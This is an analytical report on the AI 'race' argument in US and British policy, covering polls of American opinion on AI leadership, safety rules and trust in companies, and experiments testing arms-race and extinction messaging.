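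In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on 30 November for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Because the G20 includes both the United States and China, the Compact would address the claim that the rival will not accept limits. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill. Waiting for other countries to agree may leave a government without rules of its own, as believing in the race can.

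### When the argument succeeds

People who use the race argument have had the most success when they wanted the government to do nothing. Congress has passed no general AI safety law, Trump shortened the voluntary review in his June 2026 order, and the September accord sets no limit on speed. The argument's effect is hard to judge, because Congress fails to pass laws on most divisive subjects anyway.

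The race argument did not save the proposed moratorium on state AI laws, although senators who believed that rules would lose the race had reason to support it. Maria Cantwell told a hearing in May 2025 that she wanted to win against China, and by July she was sponsoring the amendment to remove the moratorium. Supporters of the moratorium were asking legislators to take power away from states, while opponents could point to children and musicians who would lose protection. The argument also failed to stop the laws in California and New York, which mainly require disclosure and so would do little to slow AI developers.

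The race argument has also failed inside the White House. In June 2026 the administration banned two of Anthropic's most advanced models for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their safeguards against hacking. Garekar points out that it had to use export-control law because there was no AI safety law. Officials who were resisting rules for fear of delay therefore delayed one of the country's leading developers at short notice, using a law written for another purpose.

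## What the public thinks about the race, the risks and the companies

In opinion polls, most Americans accept that countries are competing over AI and want the United States to lead. But when pollsters say that leading might mean weaker safety rules, most choose the rules. This may explain why Leading the Future, the political group that campaigns against AI rules, left China out of its advertisements.

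### How much Americans want to lead

In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). According to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72% chose 6 or higher and 37% chose 10. The results were almost identical when RAND asked how concerned people would be if China led.

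Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 adults conducted on 22–28 June 2026. In the survey, 43% called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% called it not too important or not at all important.

The two surveys, taken a year apart, can't show a trend because their headline figures, 72% for RAND and 43% for Pew, count different things. RAND's figure includes answers of 6, only one step above the middle of its scale, while Pew's includes only "very important" answers. Adding Pew's "somewhat" group raises its figure to 77%, which would suggest that support rose. Counting only RAND's 9s and 10s lowers its figure to about 44%, which would suggest almost no change. The surveys also used different panels, and RAND asked about using AI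 as well as developing it.

RAND concluded that the public seems to regard winning as "a top national priority". That conclusion is too strong, because people rated American leadership without comparing it with other priorities. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, which asked 2,140 adults about several aims on 24–28 September 2026. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said this about protecting workers. About half said it about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

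Support for American leadership also varies by age and party. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over called it extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The figures were 54% for Republicans and 34% for Democrats, including people who lean towards each party.

Knowing more about AI may strengthen both people's support for American leadership in it and their worries about it. RAND found that people who said they were familiar with AI applications considered American leadership more important, but were no more or less concerned about China leading. RAND reads this as a sign that many people care about the technology's opportunities as well as the rivalry with China. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, found that people who scored high on a quiz about AI were more likely to see the risks of expert-level and superhuman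 AI as good reasons not to develop it.

### Who Americans think is ahead

Although the United States leads on most measures, 36% of Americans in Pew's survey thought China was more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was. Another 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure.

A poll by the British firm Public First, also from June 2026, gave nearly the opposite result. Futurism reports that 51% of Americans in it said their country was leading and 24% said China was. Pew also let people call the countries equal, but this does not fully explain the difference. Even if everyone who chose that option had chosen the United States instead, the US share would have been 30%, still below China's 36%. Differences in the wording, the samples or the preceding questions may explain the rest. Many people probably also have no settled opinion and answer from a vague impression.

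Many Americans already rated Chinese AI research highly in 2018. That June, the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans, asking each to rate the AI research of either the United States or China against that of other industrialised countries. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of their 2019 GovAI report, shows that 46% of those asked about American research rated it above average or the best in the world, while 52% of those asked about Chinese research gave it one of those ratings. Many people who hear an official say that America must keep its lead may therefore not believe it has one.

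### What people choose when leading has a price

Survey questions about AI leadership usually leave out the trade-offs. Gallup asked about one in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group Eric Schmidt founded to continue the work of the national commission on AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 85% thought a global competition for the most advanced AI was under way and 79% thought it important for the United States to be ahead. Yet 80% wanted the government to keep rules for safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The sponsor had spent years urging the country to compete, so it had no obvious reason to want that result.

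Gallup's trade-off question did not mention China. Change Research, which polls mainly for Democratic and progressive clients, asked 2,702 registered voters about China directly on 3–7 April 2026. Swartz (2026) reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if that might give China the lead. More Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it. In the firm's survey of 2,299 voters a year earlier, majorities supported both stricter rules at home and slowing China's AI.

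The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for slower development, polled 1,040 Americans in June 2024. TIME reported that 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to get extremely powerful AI first. But the institute described the careful approach as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States. The careful option therefore included protection from rivals, and some people may have chosen it because they feared those rivals.

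Pollsters with other interests have found much the same, so wording doesn't explain the whole result. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters that a Democratic and a Republican firm ran jointly on 12–15 December 2025. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, includes a similar question about safety standards.

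| Poll | The choice | Caution | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME, June 2024 | Use the American lead to stop any country from building powerful AI, or build it as fast as possible to outpace China | 50% | 23% |
| Vigers and Lall, 2025 | Keep safety and data rules, or develop AI as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% | 9% |
| Balara, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
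| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if they slow AI development | 86% | 9% |

The race argument gets more support when pollsters ask which danger is worse. In 2024 America's New Majority Project, which is linked to the former Republican Speaker Newt Gingrich, found that 43% of voters, but only 23% of the youngest, agreed that Chinese Communist Party leadership in AI was a greater risk to safety than rapid American development. The overall figure is more than twice the share who chose speed in the Fox News poll.

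The questions in the table don't specify how much slower development would be. Someone might accept a month's delay for testing but refuse a year's, so the answers are good evidence of support for safety standards but weak evidence of support for a long slowdown. Pollsters who asked about pace found that most people wanted slower development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an Associated Press and NORC poll in which 64% of adults, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said AI was developing too fast. Only 8% said it was developing too slowly.

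That poll came about two weeks after Amodei called for pacing and Trump refused, but their dispute probably did not cause the worry. An Economist/YouGov poll in May had already found 71% saying AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). These are different polls, so the drop from 71% to 64% doesn't show that people became calmer. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

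Americans are more divided about regulating AI jointly with other countries. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 voters in May, 51% wanted to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted to act independently. About 6 in 10 Democrats favoured coordination and about 6 in 10 Republicans opposed it. America's New Majority Project found that 74% did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to keep an agreement limiting AI. The race argument therefore probably persuades most Americans that China would not slow down, but most still want American rules.

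### An experiment with arms-race messages

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether messages about an AI arms race could change people's minds. Everyone in the experiment read that leading analysts believed an arms race between the United States and China was beginning. A control group read nothing more. The others each read one of three short news articles:

- An article saying that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
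- An article warning that the arms race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- An article with the same warning and a quotation from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Participants then said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI even if this worsened the arms race, and that it should cooperate with China even if this meant giving up some advantages.

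Only the Musk article clearly changed opinion, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%. People who read it also agreed significantly more with cooperation than with investment, while the other groups agreed about equally with both. According to GovAI, many participants did not see the two policies as alternatives. The correlation between their answers was only −0.05, so a person's view of investment barely predicted their view of cooperation.

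Zhang and Dafoe's experiment did not measure the effect of being told about a race, because everyone in it, including the control group, read that an arms race was beginning. It measured only what each article added to that story. The article urging America to stay ahead changed nothing, but this doesn't show that race talk has no effect. Testing that would have required a group that read nothing about a race.

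The Musk result is also uncertain. The Musk and Hawking articles warned of the same danger, so the difference in their effects may come from the speaker, from Hawking's appeal to common humanity or from chance. The experiment's three articles and two statements gave six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be about 26%. Musk's public image has also changed so much since 2018 that repeating the experiment might give a different result.

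### Extinction stories and present harms

Some critics of catastrophic-risk claims say that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms such as bias and misinformation. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this with three experiments in 2024, registering their hypotheses in advance. The experiments had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

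Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they differed in subject but not tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing different outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

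The table shows the effect of reading the extinction headlines compared with reading nothing. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly the probability of a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
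| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, though only by about 7% of the scale's length. Most ratings for present harms rose slightly or stayed about the same, whereas they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. The exception was the impact rating in Study 2, which fell by 0.42, just missing the threshold for statistical significance. That fall did not appear in Study 3, which had a larger sample. In every group, people thought present harms more likely than existential ones.

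The paper's title is a little stronger than these results. Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, but a small effect is still possible. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The participants were volunteers from an online panel who answered just after reading five headlines, and years of news coverage might affect people differently. They could also rate every risk as very worrying, while a government with a fixed budget cannot give every risk as much money as it might want to.

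This experiment doesn't test the critics' complaint, which is largely about governments and funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, likewise says the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes and Gilardi also didn't use headlines about a race with China. Race stories might raise worry about China without reducing worry about safety, since many people in the polls hold both views, but that is conjecture.

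### Trust in companies that warn and race

AI company leaders say the technology could be catastrophic, yet they are hurrying to build it. In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these leaders, including 45% who had none. Only 3% trusted them a lot.

Many of the people who distrust the leaders of AI companies share those leaders' fears. In the same poll, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Since 74% distrusted the leaders, at least 47% must hold both views, assuming that the same people answered both questions.

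It is less clear why people distrust the companies. In May 2026 CBS News and YouGov asked 2,064 adults why companies encourage people to use AI. Large majorities thought the companies wanted more power and wanted to replace human workers, according to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026). Smaller majorities named scientific and medical advances and making people's tasks easier. The companies' warnings could raise or lower trust. A company that asks for limits on its own business may seem honest, or people may think it would stop if it believed its own warnings. Others may hear the warnings as boasts, as the critics of "criti-hype" do.

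Polls cannot yet distinguish between these possibilities. Amodei's call for pacing in September was a good opportunity to test them, but Quinnipiac does not seem to have asked its question about company leaders just before it. In April 2025, Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) had asked a different question, whether the people and organisations leading AI development represented respondents' interests. The answers to the two questions can't be used to measure a trend, and neither can RAND's and Pew's results.

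Americans do not trust the government much more than the companies. Two thirds told CBS News that government policy would probably or certainly fail to ensure that AI is used appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. Neither party had a clear advantage on the issue, as 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither.

People seem to prefer that outside experts test AI. In Gallup's survey, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% who wanted the government to do it and 37% who wanted each company to. Amodei's embedded evaluators would come close to meeting this preference if people believed the evaluators were independent. Opinions about who should regulate AI are less firm, the Fox News poll suggests, since 28% of voters thought the technology industry should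 oversee it, slightly more than chose Congress or the states.

Average trust can also stay steady while trust within each party changes a lot. Rutgers University researchers asked about confidence in AI to act in the public interest in late 2024 and again in August 2026. According to their *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), overall confidence barely changed and stood at 46% in August, but it fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican between the two surveys, and some people were probably judging the president as much as the technology. Majorities of both parties still wanted strict regulation.

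### Whether promises and warnings wear out

Public worry about AI has risen over a period when warnings were common. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 63% of respondents were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. If people were tiring of warnings that haven't come true, their worry should have fallen. But AI also became much more capable in that time, so growing evidence of danger could have outweighed any fatigue.

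Gallup has asked the same question about trust in companies for several years, so its results are better evidence of a trend than most of these polls. In Gallup (2026), 27% said they trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, a small drop from 31% in 2025. Trust had risen slightly in each of the previous two years and is still higher than in 2023 and 2024. The timing is odd if broken promises destroy trust, because trust rose while people were still waiting for much of what the companies had promised and fell in a year when AI progressed faster than most forecasters expected.

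One possible explanation is that most people never tracked whether the forecasts came true and judge companies by what AI might do to their jobs and families. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could "just see a train of self-driving trucks" running day and night on the motorway. Someone who expects to lose a job to AI has no reason to be reassured when the technology works as promised. Another possibility is that people far from the research treat each warning as new, as they did with promises about animal organs in Brown and Michael's interviews. Researchers could test this by showing some participants a list of earlier warnings that failed, giving everyone a new warning, and comparing how worried the two groups are.

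### Beyond the United States

Most of this evidence is about Americans, and their answers may not apply elsewhere. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* reports that Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. In 11 of them, a clear majority thought China was ahead on AI capability and innovation. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. People who thought China was ahead did not necessarily trust it most, so a country's reputation for AI may not bring it the influence that those who describe AI as a race expect the leader to gain.

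Zhang and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that they planned to survey people in China about cooperation with the United States. Polls there would be harder to interpret, because people may be careful about criticising official policy to a stranger. But the race argument depends on what China will accept, and American polls measure only what Americans think.
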